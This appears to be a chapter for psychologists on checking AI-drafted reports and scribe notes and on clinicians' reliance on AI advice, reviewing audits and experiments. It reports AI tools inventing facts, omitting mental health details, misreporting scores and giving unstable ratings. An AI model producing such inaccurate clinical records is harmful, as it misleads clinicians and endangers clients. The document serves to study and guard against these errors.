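A plausibility check probably won't catch any of these errors. A T score of 69, almost two standard deviations above the mean, and restlessness in a schoolboy are both what one might expect in ADHD, so together they make the diagnosis look well founded. LLMs generate text that is likely given the surrounding text, so their errors tend to fit the context. The work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy is similarly concerned that AI's plausible interpretations can be mistaken for clinical understanding.

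For the source check, she looks in her file for support for each factual statement in the draft. The printout has 55 in the T score column and 69 in the percentile column, so the tool has reported the percentile as the T score. A T score of 69 would put him at about the 97th percentile. She finds nothing to support the sentence about his teachers. It might still be true, and she can ask him, but she has no basis for putting it in a report.

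The file has no line to compare the diagnosis with, so the psychologist has to compare it with the diagnostic criteria, using only the evidence that passed the source check. For ADHD, the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires that several symptoms were present before the age of 12 and that no other disorder explains them better. She knows nothing about the client's childhood, and his depression score adds another possible explanation for his poor concentration, besides grief and lack of sleep. ADHD remains possible, so she should leave the question open in her report, ask for school records or speak to a relative, and perhaps test him again when he is sleeping better.

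If she had judged the diagnosis before correcting the facts, she would have found it convincing, because the misread score and the invented teachers both supported it.

To find omissions, the psychologist has to go through her notes and check whether each important point appears in the draft. This is how she finds the missing remark about sleep, which checking the draft's statements against the file would not reveal. A plausibility check can also help, since an experienced clinician may find it odd that a report on poor concentration never mentions sleep.

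Checking an AI output against its source does not catch errors in the source itself. If a psychologist entered the wrong year of birth for a client, the test software would compare him with the wrong age group, and the draft could still match the printout. She would notice only if the score seemed inconsistent with what she had observed during the test. Similarly, if an AI scribe mishears a client, the note may match the transcript even though both differ from the recording.

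| Type of error | Plausibility check | Source check | Data from many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Only if it conflicts with something she knows | Yes, because nothing in the file supports it | Show how often the tool invents facts |
| Omission | Sometimes, if she expects the topic | Yes, if she works from the file to the draft | Show what the tool tends to leave out |
| Unsupported inference | Yes, once she has corrected the facts | Partly, by removing false premises | Show how often the tool's conclusions hold up |
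| Wrong score | Only if the score is surprising | Yes, unless the printout is also wrong | Show how often the tool misreads scores |
| Group bias | Rarely | No | Necessary |
| Unstable answer | Not from a single output | Not from a single output | Necessary, though a few repeat runs can give a warning |

Group bias is the hardest of these for one psychologist to detect. If the tool suggests ADHD more readily for men than for women with the same symptoms, every line of this man's report could still be correct. She could change his sex in the notes and run them again, but a different diagnosis might only reflect variation between runs. She would need to run both versions several times, and would then know only about this one case. Someone has to compare the tool's errors across many clients to find out whether it treats groups differently, which is realistically a job for the developer, a health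 service or a regulator.

### What AI scribes get wrong

The evidence on AI scribes comes mostly from general medicine, where investigators have compared notes with recordings. Ontario's purchasing agency approved 20 AI scribes for health professionals. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the agency's evaluators had noticed incorrect, invented or incomplete information in notes from most of the approved vendors. The agency also approved the vendors without comprehensively evaluating whether they had dealt with the risk of bias.

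The evaluators tested 20 AI scribes on two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. Nine scribes invented information about the patient, according to the news report *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Two conversations are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the products have probably changed since the tests, which took place before the scribes were recommended to Ontario doctors in 2024. Physicians also objected to the audit, according to the medical publisher JMIR. Still, it is worrying for psychologists that the most common of these errors was missing mental health details.

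Some AI-generated notes described patients as anxious when nothing in the recordings suggested it, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Hardly anyone would question that description, because many patients are anxious. A psychologist who was in the room might object, but a colleague reading the note a year later would have no reason to doubt it.

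Two studies from April 2026 compared AI scribes with human note-takers and reached opposite results. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran four simulated consultations in Australian general practice, one of them about mental health. In each, the doctor typed notes as usual while four commercial scribes generated their own. Three experienced general practitioners watched the video of each consultation and rated the 20 notes without knowing who or what had produced them. The doctors' notes averaged 38 out of 50, and the four scribes' notes averaged between 40 and 45. The overall difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.071), which is unsurprising with four cases.

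Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues compared notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five simulated primary care visits, with 30 raters using the same rating scale. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*. The gap was widest for a patient with acute back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. The AI notes fell short most on thoroughness.

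The studies may well differ because they set different tasks. Foo and colleagues' doctors had to write while they ran the consultation, whereas Reddy's note-takers worked from an audio recording and had nothing else to attend to. Reddy's recordings were also harder for software. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits had speakers with accents, another had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks. A psychologist with a quiet office and a client who speaks the language the scribe handles best might expect results closer to the Australian ones, but she shouldn't count on them for everyone she sees. Reddy and colleagues regard scribe notes as drafts that clinicians must review and edit, according to The Hospitalist.

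Foo and colleagues also found a problem with source checks. One AI scribe had the most hallucinations (invented content), but the doctors' notes came second. The raters had to count anything they could not verify from the transcript as a hallucination, and most of the doctors' hallucinations were clinical reasoning that they had not said aloud. One doctor had written that the patient's body mass index was high when the consultation mentioned only weight. Another had listed a liver function test after telling the patient that they would "get some blood tests done".

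A mismatch between a note and a recording is a reason to check the note, but it isn't always an error, because the psychologist's memory is also a source. For example, she may add that a client yawned throughout the attention test, which a transcript wouldn't show. Her memory of the session also makes her the best person to check the note, and she should do it soon afterward, while she can still tell what she observed from what the software added.

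Even though they had just watched the video, the raters did not agree well on what counted as a hallucination. Their agreement was good for accuracy (0.75, where 1 is perfect) and thoroughness (0.88) but only 0.30 for freedom from hallucination. One rater gave the doctors' notes an average of 27 points and another gave them 46. Two careful reviewers of the same AI note may therefore find different errors.

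### Few studies of AI-drafted psychological reports

Psychological reports are longer and more interpretive than consultation notes, and researchers have studied them much less. Farmer (2025), in *AI in psychoeducational assessment*, surveyed 100 US school psychologists who used AI at work, of whom 45 used it for reports. Most of the 45 had it rewrite sections for clarity (69 percent) or generate recommendations (67 percent). None relied on it for a whole report, so the psychologist with the six-page ADHD draft is using AI for more of the report than any of them did. Almost all (94 percent) edited the AI's text before using it, but they might have only changed the wording rather than corrected scores against the source.

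*Human vs. Machine* (Lockwood, Farmer and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison. It had 249 licensed US psychologists rate reports written from mock data by ChatGPT-4 and by human psychologists. The detailed results here come from *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?*, a page by NovoPsych, which sells AI report-writing software. The four cases were children whose data met the criteria for ADHD, intellectual disability, depression or generalised anxiety. The human summaries were rated average or higher by 65 percent of raters, against 52 percent for the AI's. The AI's recommendations did better than the human ones, at 73 percent against 55. About 43 percent of raters would have been comfortable signing the AI report, and 50 percent the human one. The psychologists who wrote reports took two and a half hours on each, and the AI took a minute and a half.

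The psychologists rated overall quality, readability, writing style, organisation, the summary and the recommendations, but not whether the reports matched the test data. A report that gave a percentile in place of a T score could have done well on all six, so the study is better evidence about how plausible AI reports seem than about how accurate they are. The study also used a 2023 model and unedited AI drafts.

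NovoPsych acknowledges that there is little research on reports that a clinician has reviewed. But its summaries also need to be checked against their sources. It describes AI scribes in the Australian study as significantly better than humans at avoiding hallucinations, although one of the AI scribes had the most hallucinations. The significance test compared all five note-takers together and showed only that some of them differed. In the pairwise accuracy tests in the appendix to *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (2026), the doctors' notes did not differ significantly from the first AI scribe's.

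There are still few studies of AI-drafted psychological reports. *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of quality, hallucination and client satisfaction. On a related task, *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations* tested an AI-assisted tool against UK psychiatric trainees. Psychologists most need a study that plants known errors in AI-drafted reports, gives reviewers the full file and counts the errors they find.

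### Different scores from the same interview

When an LLM derives a score from an interview, the psychologist may have nothing to check it against. She can compare a T score with a printout, but if a tool uses a transcript to rate the client's depression at 13 out of 24, she can reread the transcript and won't find that score in it.

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, tested how much such a number depends on the tool. He used 189 research interviews with adults who had also completed the PHQ-8, an eight-symptom depression questionnaire with a usual screening threshold of 10. He built 880 "raters" by combining 11 openly available LLMs with different instructions, answer formats, scoring rules and versions of the transcript. A developer might make any of these choices, and a clinician would never see them.

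The choice of model explained 30.0 percent of the variance in scores, almost three times the 10.5 percent explained by stable differences between participants. No participant got the same verdict from all 880 raters. Half the raters flagged one participant whose PHQ-8 score of 5 was well below the threshold.

Restricting the comparison to more accurate raters reduced disagreement less than one might hope. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a tool scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two picked at random still disagreed about 40 percent of participants. Two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had nearly identical AUCs in their typical set-ups (0.81 and 0.80). In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on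 the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, so a clinic that chose a tool by its AUC would not know whether to expect many missed cases or many false alarms.

When Lin made a trivial change, reversing the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged shifted by a median of 21 percentage points. Among people below the screening threshold, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were flagged more often than their depression scores predicted. Women's questionnaire scores were slightly higher than men's, but 16 percent of raters scored men higher.

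In Lin's results, agreement across rewordings of the same request was a much better sign of accuracy than consistency among the eight symptom scores, which was unrelated to accuracy across raters. The psychologist could therefore run her notes through the tool three times, wording the request differently each time. If she gets ADHD twice and depression once, she knows that the suggestion is unstable. She learns less if she gets ADHD all three times, because a tool can repeat the same mistake.

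A clinic can do more than an individual, for example by adjusting each rater's threshold for flagging people. In an exploratory analysis, Lin did this using questionnaire results from 40 participants. Average accuracy rose from 61 to 75 percent, and the share of participants on whom two raters disagreed fell from 40 to 20 percent. The raters now flagged similar numbers of people but still disagreed about which ones.

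These models were small by current standards, with at most 21 billion parameters, and Lin had them choose an answer without reasoning first. Larger models in his set ranked people better, though even the largest varied widely in how many people they flagged. The leading commercial models may do better. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so it is possible that psychologists would disagree nearly as much. The main findings were similar in 86 further interviews from the same laboratory.

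### When the second opinion shares the psychologist's bias

Psychologists may also want a second opinion from an LLM, particularly if they work alone. Agreement between the psychologist and the LLM is reassuring to the extent that each could have gone wrong independently. If both opinions rest on the same assumption, they will agree whether or not it is correct, and the psychologist will find the LLM's opinion plausible because she makes the same assumption.

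In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) looked for shared biases of this kind. They studied the decisions of Polish disability boards, which determine whether a person needs constant or long-term care. They gave fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each physician, psychologist and model rated the person's level of functioning and decided whether to grant support.

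The team tested for two well-known biases. To test for anchoring, they either spread the person's difficulties evenly through the description or put them all at the start. To test for stereotyping, they attached a photograph showing either an unhappy expression or a neutral or happy one. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the LLMs. This is weak evidence that the biases were absent, because the samples were small and the changes may have been too subtle. The anchoring test also varied only the order of facts in a case description, so it does not show whether reading an AI draft first would anchor a psychologist.

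Under the Polish rules, the decision to grant support depends on whether a person can meet their "basic life needs". Most physicians took this to mean bodily functioning and self-care, such as eating, dressing and getting out of bed. Most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs. The LLMs' definitions mostly resembled the physicians'. Psychologists granted support 5.35 times on average, physicians 3.67 times and LLMs 3.57 times, although physicians and psychologists had rated the level of functioning similarly.

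Disagreement with an LLM can be more informative than agreement. A physician on one of these boards who asked an LLM for a second opinion would probably have found its answer sensible. Checking sources would not have helped him, because neither he nor the LLM had any facts wrong. A psychologist on the same board would have been better placed, because the LLM's answer would have conflicted with her own and given her a reason to ask what "basic need" meant in each.

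In the ADHD case the lack of independence is more obvious, because the LLM had only what the psychologist typed. The doctor's referral was about concentration, so the psychologist chose an attention test and an ADHD questionnaire, and asked more about work than about childhood. The draft reflects these choices, so if it suggests ADHD, that is hardly independent confirmation. She would learn more by giving her raw material to a colleague who had not seen the draft, or by asking the LLM for the strongest argument against ADHD and checking it against her file.

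### Recommended treatments depend on the question

Treatment recommendations are also difficult to check because experts often disagree about the right answer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) therefore audited what LLMs recommend without using an answer key. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, including one of adult ADHD and one of a recent, uncomplicated bereavement. Each had three versions, in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver or the person concerned. They followed each version with five questions, one open and four about a particular type of treatment, and asked 41 models every combination three times, which produced 35,055 responses. Separately, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same cases, from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent).

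The models advised consulting a professional in 95 percent of answers to caregivers and patients, but in only 66 percent of answers to clinicians. Clinicians also got more specific advice, including doses and the order in which to try treatments. This is reasonable if the clinician can judge the advice, but a psychologist sees fewer warnings than her clients do, so a missing caveat is not a sign of confidence. The comparison is imperfect because the clinician's version of the question always named the disorder, while the other versions often only described the symptoms.

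Between 3 and 14 percent of each model's recommendations were treatments that the same model had rated below zero for the same case. Some of these recommendations don't contradict the ratings, because the ratings were for a first treatment and many of the recommendations were for later ones. For example, the models often recommended antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but nearly always as an addition if the first drug had not worked well enough. A clinician who read only the drug's name, and not when to use it, would misunderstand the recommendation.

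The wording of the question clearly affected the models' recommendations. When Flathers and colleagues asked about a particular type of treatment, 136 of the 777 options that the models commonly recommended had an average rating below zero, compared with 8 of 239 when they asked openly what the model would recommend. A psychologist who asks whether there are any medications for a client may therefore get suggestions that the model would not have made in response to an open question, so it is safer to start with the open question.

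Flathers and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise the disorder. For the ADHD report, this means that if the psychologist asks for treatments for a man with ADHD, she may get a list that textbooks would support. The list would pass a plausibility check even if the diagnosis she typed in was wrong. In the audit, the models gave an average of five recommendations for bereavement in answer to the open question, compared with 11.8 across all cases. The man may therefore get quite different advice depending on whether she describes him as inattentive or grieving.

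### What one risk flag means

Suppose the psychologist's clinic also uses a statistical tool that flags clients at risk of a rare but serious event, such as a suicide attempt within the next year, and it flags one of her clients. She should check that the tool used the right inputs, but to judge how likely the event is, she needs the tool's positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct.

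The following figures are invented. The clinic has 10,000 clients, and the event will happen to 0.5 percent of them, or 50 people. The tool has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so it flags 40 of these 50 and misses 10. It has a specificity of 90 percent, so among the 9,950 people to whom the event will not happen, it correctly leaves 8,955 alone and wrongly flags 995. The psychologist and her colleagues therefore see 1,035 flags, of which 40 are true. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

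Positive predictive value = (0.005 × 0.80) / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.10) = 0.004 / 0.1035 ≈ 0.039

About 4 percent of flags are correct, although both accuracy figures sound good. People without the outcome outnumber those with it by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces about 25 false alarms for every correct flag.

A flag means that the client belongs to a group whose risk of attempting suicide is about eight times the clinic's average, which is a good reason to ask about suicidal thoughts soon. The psychologist cannot conclude that the client will probably attempt suicide, because 96 percent of flagged clients will not. Finding nothing worrying when she asks doesn't mean the tool has malfunctioned, since most flags will be false alarms even if it works exactly as described. To check whether it does, the clinic would have to follow up many clients, including those without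 flags.

The calculation also depends on what the psychologist already knows about the client. If he has harmed himself before and she would have put his risk at 10 percent without the tool, the same flag raises her estimate to about 47 percent. This assumes that the tool is as accurate for people like him as for everyone else. It also assumes that earlier self-harm is not one of the tool's inputs, because otherwise she would be counting it twice.

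A missing flag needs the same care. In the invented clinic, 8,965 people have no flag, and the event will happen to 10 of them, roughly one in 900. But for the client whose risk the psychologist put at 10 percent, a missing flag lowers that risk only to about 2.4 percent, still nearly five times the clinic's average. The "low risk" label on the teenager in the Krzywosz-Rynkiewicz and Ciepliński example has the same limitation.

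## How clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice

A psychologist may know how much a risk flag should change her estimate and still give it too much or too little weight. Researchers study this by showing clinicians AI advice, some of it wrong, and recording their decisions. Nearly all the clinicians in these experiments are physicians, so psychologists have to rely mostly on evidence from medicine.

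### Errors of commission and omission

Two experiments in radiology separate van Zyl's two types of error, commission (accepting a wrong suggestion) and omission (missing something the tool did not flag). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On the scans where the AI marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

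The omission error appears in a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 percent. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Something similar could happen in a psychologist's interview. If a tool doesn't flag self-harm, the psychologist may not ask about it, and so never hear the answer that would have shown the tool was wrong.

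Both errors are forms of over-reliance, which means giving a tool more weight than it deserves. Under-reliance means dismissing or ignoring correct advice. Either can harm the client, but professional guidance covers under-reliance less, perhaps because a psychologist who ignores a correct warning looks much like one exercising independent judgment.

### Two measures of reliance

How often clinicians agree with a tool is a poor measure of how well they use it. If a psychologist correctly suspects depression and the tool gives the same result, her agreement doesn't show whether she would have noticed a mistake. Cases in which one of them is right and the other is wrong are more informative.

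Relative AI reliance is how often a clinician switches to the AI's advice when her first judgment was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first judgment when it was right and the advice was wrong. Ideally both would be 100 percent. A clinician who always follows the advice scores 100 percent on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, and one who never follows it scores the reverse, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

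In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to measure how 46 physicians who work in dermatology responded to right and wrong AI advice. The advice came from CORA, an LLM tool that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it relied on beside its answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and finally kept or changed the original choice.

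The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent without CORA to 82.6 percent with it. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. By the paper's counts, CORA's own answers were right in about 87.5 percent of the decisions, so physicians using the tool were still less accurate than the tool alone.

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and CORA right, a relative AI reliance of 64.3 percent. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA wrong, a relative self-reliance of 64.6 percent. The second figure is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51 to 78 percent. These physicians were clearly not deferring blindly, but they rejected good advice about a third of the time and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one about as often.

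The experiment may overstate how much CORA helped. Everyone got a second look at each question, so some physicians might have corrected themselves without advice. The experiment also used only questions for which CORA had found enough relevant material, which a clinician cannot count on in practice.

### What happens in 100 reviewed decisions

Suppose a clinician makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI tool, such as whether a client meets the criteria for a disorder. In this invented example, she would be right in 70 on her own, and the AI is right in 90. Both are right in 63, only the AI is right in 27, only the clinician is right in 7, and both are wrong in 3. Applying Chanda and colleagues' two rates gives the following result.

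| First judgment and AI advice | Decisions | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 63 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 27 | 17.4 (64.3 percent of 27) |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 7 | 4.5 (64.6 percent of 7) |
| Both wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | About 85 |

As a formula:

Right after review = both right + (relative AI reliance × AI alone right) + (relative self-reliance × clinician alone right)

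The clinician makes 85 correct decisions with the AI, 15 more than without it. If the clinic had accepted every AI answer without review, it would have had 90 correct decisions. Her review corrects between four and five of the AI's mistakes, but in nearly ten other cases she keeps her own wrong answer when the AI's was right.

With these numbers, human review does not always add safety. A clinician who never gave up a right answer would still have to accept more than 20 of the 27 right corrections (74 percent) for her review to improve on the AI alone. If she kept her right answers only 65 percent of the time, she would have to accept about 83 percent of the right corrections.

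The figure of 63 is 70 percent of 90, which assumes that the clinician and the AI make their mistakes independently. If they tended to make the same mistakes, she would correct fewer of the AI's errors, and if she was right only where the AI was also right, her review could only lower accuracy. The table also assumes that she never changes an answer the AI agrees with. That is nearly true of Chanda and colleagues' physicians, although the study's counts imply that in six of 736 decisions a physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA shared.

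A more important assumption is that the AI is better than the clinician. If the AI were right in only 60 of the 100 decisions, with independent mistakes and the same two rates, about 72 decisions would be correct after the clinician's review. That is 12 more than the AI would get right alone and two more than the clinician would. A psychologist who uses an LLM that nobody has tested for her purpose may well be in this position. When she should overrule a tool therefore depends on how accurate it is, and she often lacks evidence about that.

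The total also counts every mistake as equally serious. In the first example, review introduces about twice as many errors as it removes, so it would still reduce harm if the errors it removed were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as those it introduced. This is quite possible when the AI's error is missing a suicidal client and the clinician's is making an unnecessary phone call. An employer who wants to drop review because the AI scores higher on average would need to show which clients its mistakes affect.

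### How cited sources and explanations affect reliance

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the two reliance rates, which the example treats as fixed, varied with what physicians thought of CORA's sources. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched in 93 of 121 cases (77 percent) if they judged that at least one source supported its answer, and in 17 of 50 (34 percent) if they judged that none did.

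When CORA was wrong, physicians who thought a source supported its answer kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35 percent), compared with 23 of 25 (92 percent) for those who saw no support.

It was reasonable to take the sources into account, because CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, against 65.8 percent of the others. But a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. For the ADHD report, an LLM might cite a guideline that lists poor concentration as a symptom of adult ADHD. The citation would be real and relevant, but it would not show that this man has ADHD rather than grief and too little sleep.

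These results do not prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some who already found the answer convincing may have judged the sources more favorably. Chanda and colleagues did not vary source quality experimentally, and the self-reliance comparison covers only 48 decisions. They mention earlier research in which citations raised people's trust in LLM answers even when the citations were chosen at random, but the participants were not experts and their trust was only self-reported.

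Other kinds of explanation have mixed effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which clinicians used AI. Thirteen tested whether explaining the AI's output improved performance. It did in five, made no difference in six and made performance worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong.

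A visible explanation can help a psychologist who checks whether it supports the recommendation, but it can also reassure her enough that she doesn't check. This complicates rules that treat such explanations as a safeguard, as the FDA's exemption for reviewable software does.

### Training and experience protect only partly

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians trained in AI resist its wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

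Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because the score covered all six cases, the drop in the three with errors would have been roughly 28 points if the other three were unaffected. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70 percent in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

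Everyone in the trial had received training, so the results do not show that training is useless. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Planting errors in half the cases made the tool much less reliable than many clinicians would expect, although physicians who noticed one error had good reason to distrust the rest of its advice.

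Experience in the field helps somewhat more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly.

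The most experienced group therefore resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often but still misread most of those mammograms. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. It therefore overstates the harm from wrong suggestions alone.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, ran an experiment closer to psychological assessment. Their software underlines sentences in a child's records that match the DSM-5 criteria for autism, counts the criteria and suggests whether the child has the condition. Twenty-one paediatric clinicians and trainees each judged two cases with the software and two without. Trainees were right in 69 percent of decisions when the suggestion was right and in none when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right in 56 percent of decisions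 when the suggestion was right and in 67 percent when it was wrong.

Only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the figure of zero could easily have been higher with a few more trainees. Trained clinicians are also unlikely to do better with wrong advice than with right advice. The finding on confidence is more useful. Participants' confidence was high whether or not the software's suggestion was correct, so a psychologist may not be able to tell from how certain she feels that a tool's suggestion is wrong.

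Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians were poor at using patients' results to recognise that an AI tool was wrong. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The labels did not predict the drug's effect, since in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with it and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw immediately whether each patient recovered.

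They gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. One reason may be that acting on the label produced results that seemed to confirm it. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48 percent of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug.

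This can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to the AI was arguably sensible, since the disease was invented and the physicians had no other knowledge of it. Psychologists know their field, but they rarely learn the outcome of a decision within seconds, or what would have happened if they had decided differently.

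How much these experiments should worry clinicians is open to dispute. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the research on physicians and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence of benefit is stronger for some tasks. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. But a psychologist's decisions are more like diagnosing written cases than looking for a tumour in a standard image, and Sánchez found no comparable benefit for written cases.

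### Antidepressants: good advice ignored, bad advice followed

The experiment closest to mental health care found over-reliance and under-reliance in the same clinicians. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, 89 percent of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and twelve with one. Two-thirds of the recommendations were right and the rest were wrong. The researchers wrote all the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine-learning models.

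Five experts in psychiatric drugs rated each option for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. The rise to 0.384 with right advice was not statistically significant, but the fall to 0.299 with wrong advice was. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

Every right recommendation was the best choice, so a clinician who followed them all would have scored 1 on those cases. The average of 0.384 shows that most clinicians made little use of them. Yet the wrong recommendations lowered scores. A clinic that worried only about over-reliance might have told these clinicians to be more sceptical, and they would probably have ignored even more of the good advice.

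Explanations did not solve the problem. When Jacobs and colleagues listed four features of the patient's history as the reasons for a wrong recommendation, the average dropped to 0.262. Clinicians could easily recognise these features in the case description, which may have made the recommendation look better founded than it was.

Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity. More familiar clinicians were also slightly less accurate and slightly more confident. They rated the recommendations as more helpful even though they followed them less often, so a clinic can't learn how its staff rely on a tool by asking whether they like it.

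"Accuracy" here means agreement with five experts, and no patient took any of the drugs. The low score without advice suggests that ordinary prescribers often choose differently from these experts, which is not always a mistake because several treatments may be reasonable. Jacobs and colleagues also presented every recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one of them, whereas in practice they would use the same tool for months.

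A trial that Sánchez reviewed also suggests that physicians can fail to benefit from a good tool. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice or asked GPT-4 poor questions, but the average scores don't show which.

### The evidence from psychologists

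In a blinded study, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), forty Swedish psychologists and three psychotherapists read letters to a newspaper's mental health advice column. Each letter came with two replies, one by the newspaper's expert and one by a tool based on GPT-4. Without knowing which was which, the participants rated the replies, said which they preferred and guessed who had written each.

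Participants guessed the author correctly 45 percent of the time, no better than chance. Replies the AI had actually written scored higher than the experts' on two of three measures of empathy, and about the same on scientific quality. But participants preferred the reply they believed an expert had written in 93.55 percent of cases. They rated replies they attributed to an expert 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for those they attributed to AI.

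If psychologists mark down advice because they think it comes from AI, they will sometimes reject good advice. However, Franke Föyen and colleagues did not tell participants who had written the replies, so psychologists who found a reply warm and sensible may have concluded from this that a person wrote it. To test whether beliefs about the source affect ratings, researchers would have to show the same reply to different psychologists and label it at random as human or AI. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a person, so prejudice is at least plausible.

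The Swedish participants also had no client to treat and no decision to revise, so neither reliance measure can be calculated from the study. Their preferences are indirect evidence of under-reliance. In Wodziński and colleagues' study, the 17 psychologists made disability decisions without seeing any AI advice.

Few studies in this literature include psychologists. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 participants, and only one recruited mental health professionals. Twenty-nine used images or video, and two took place in real clinical settings.

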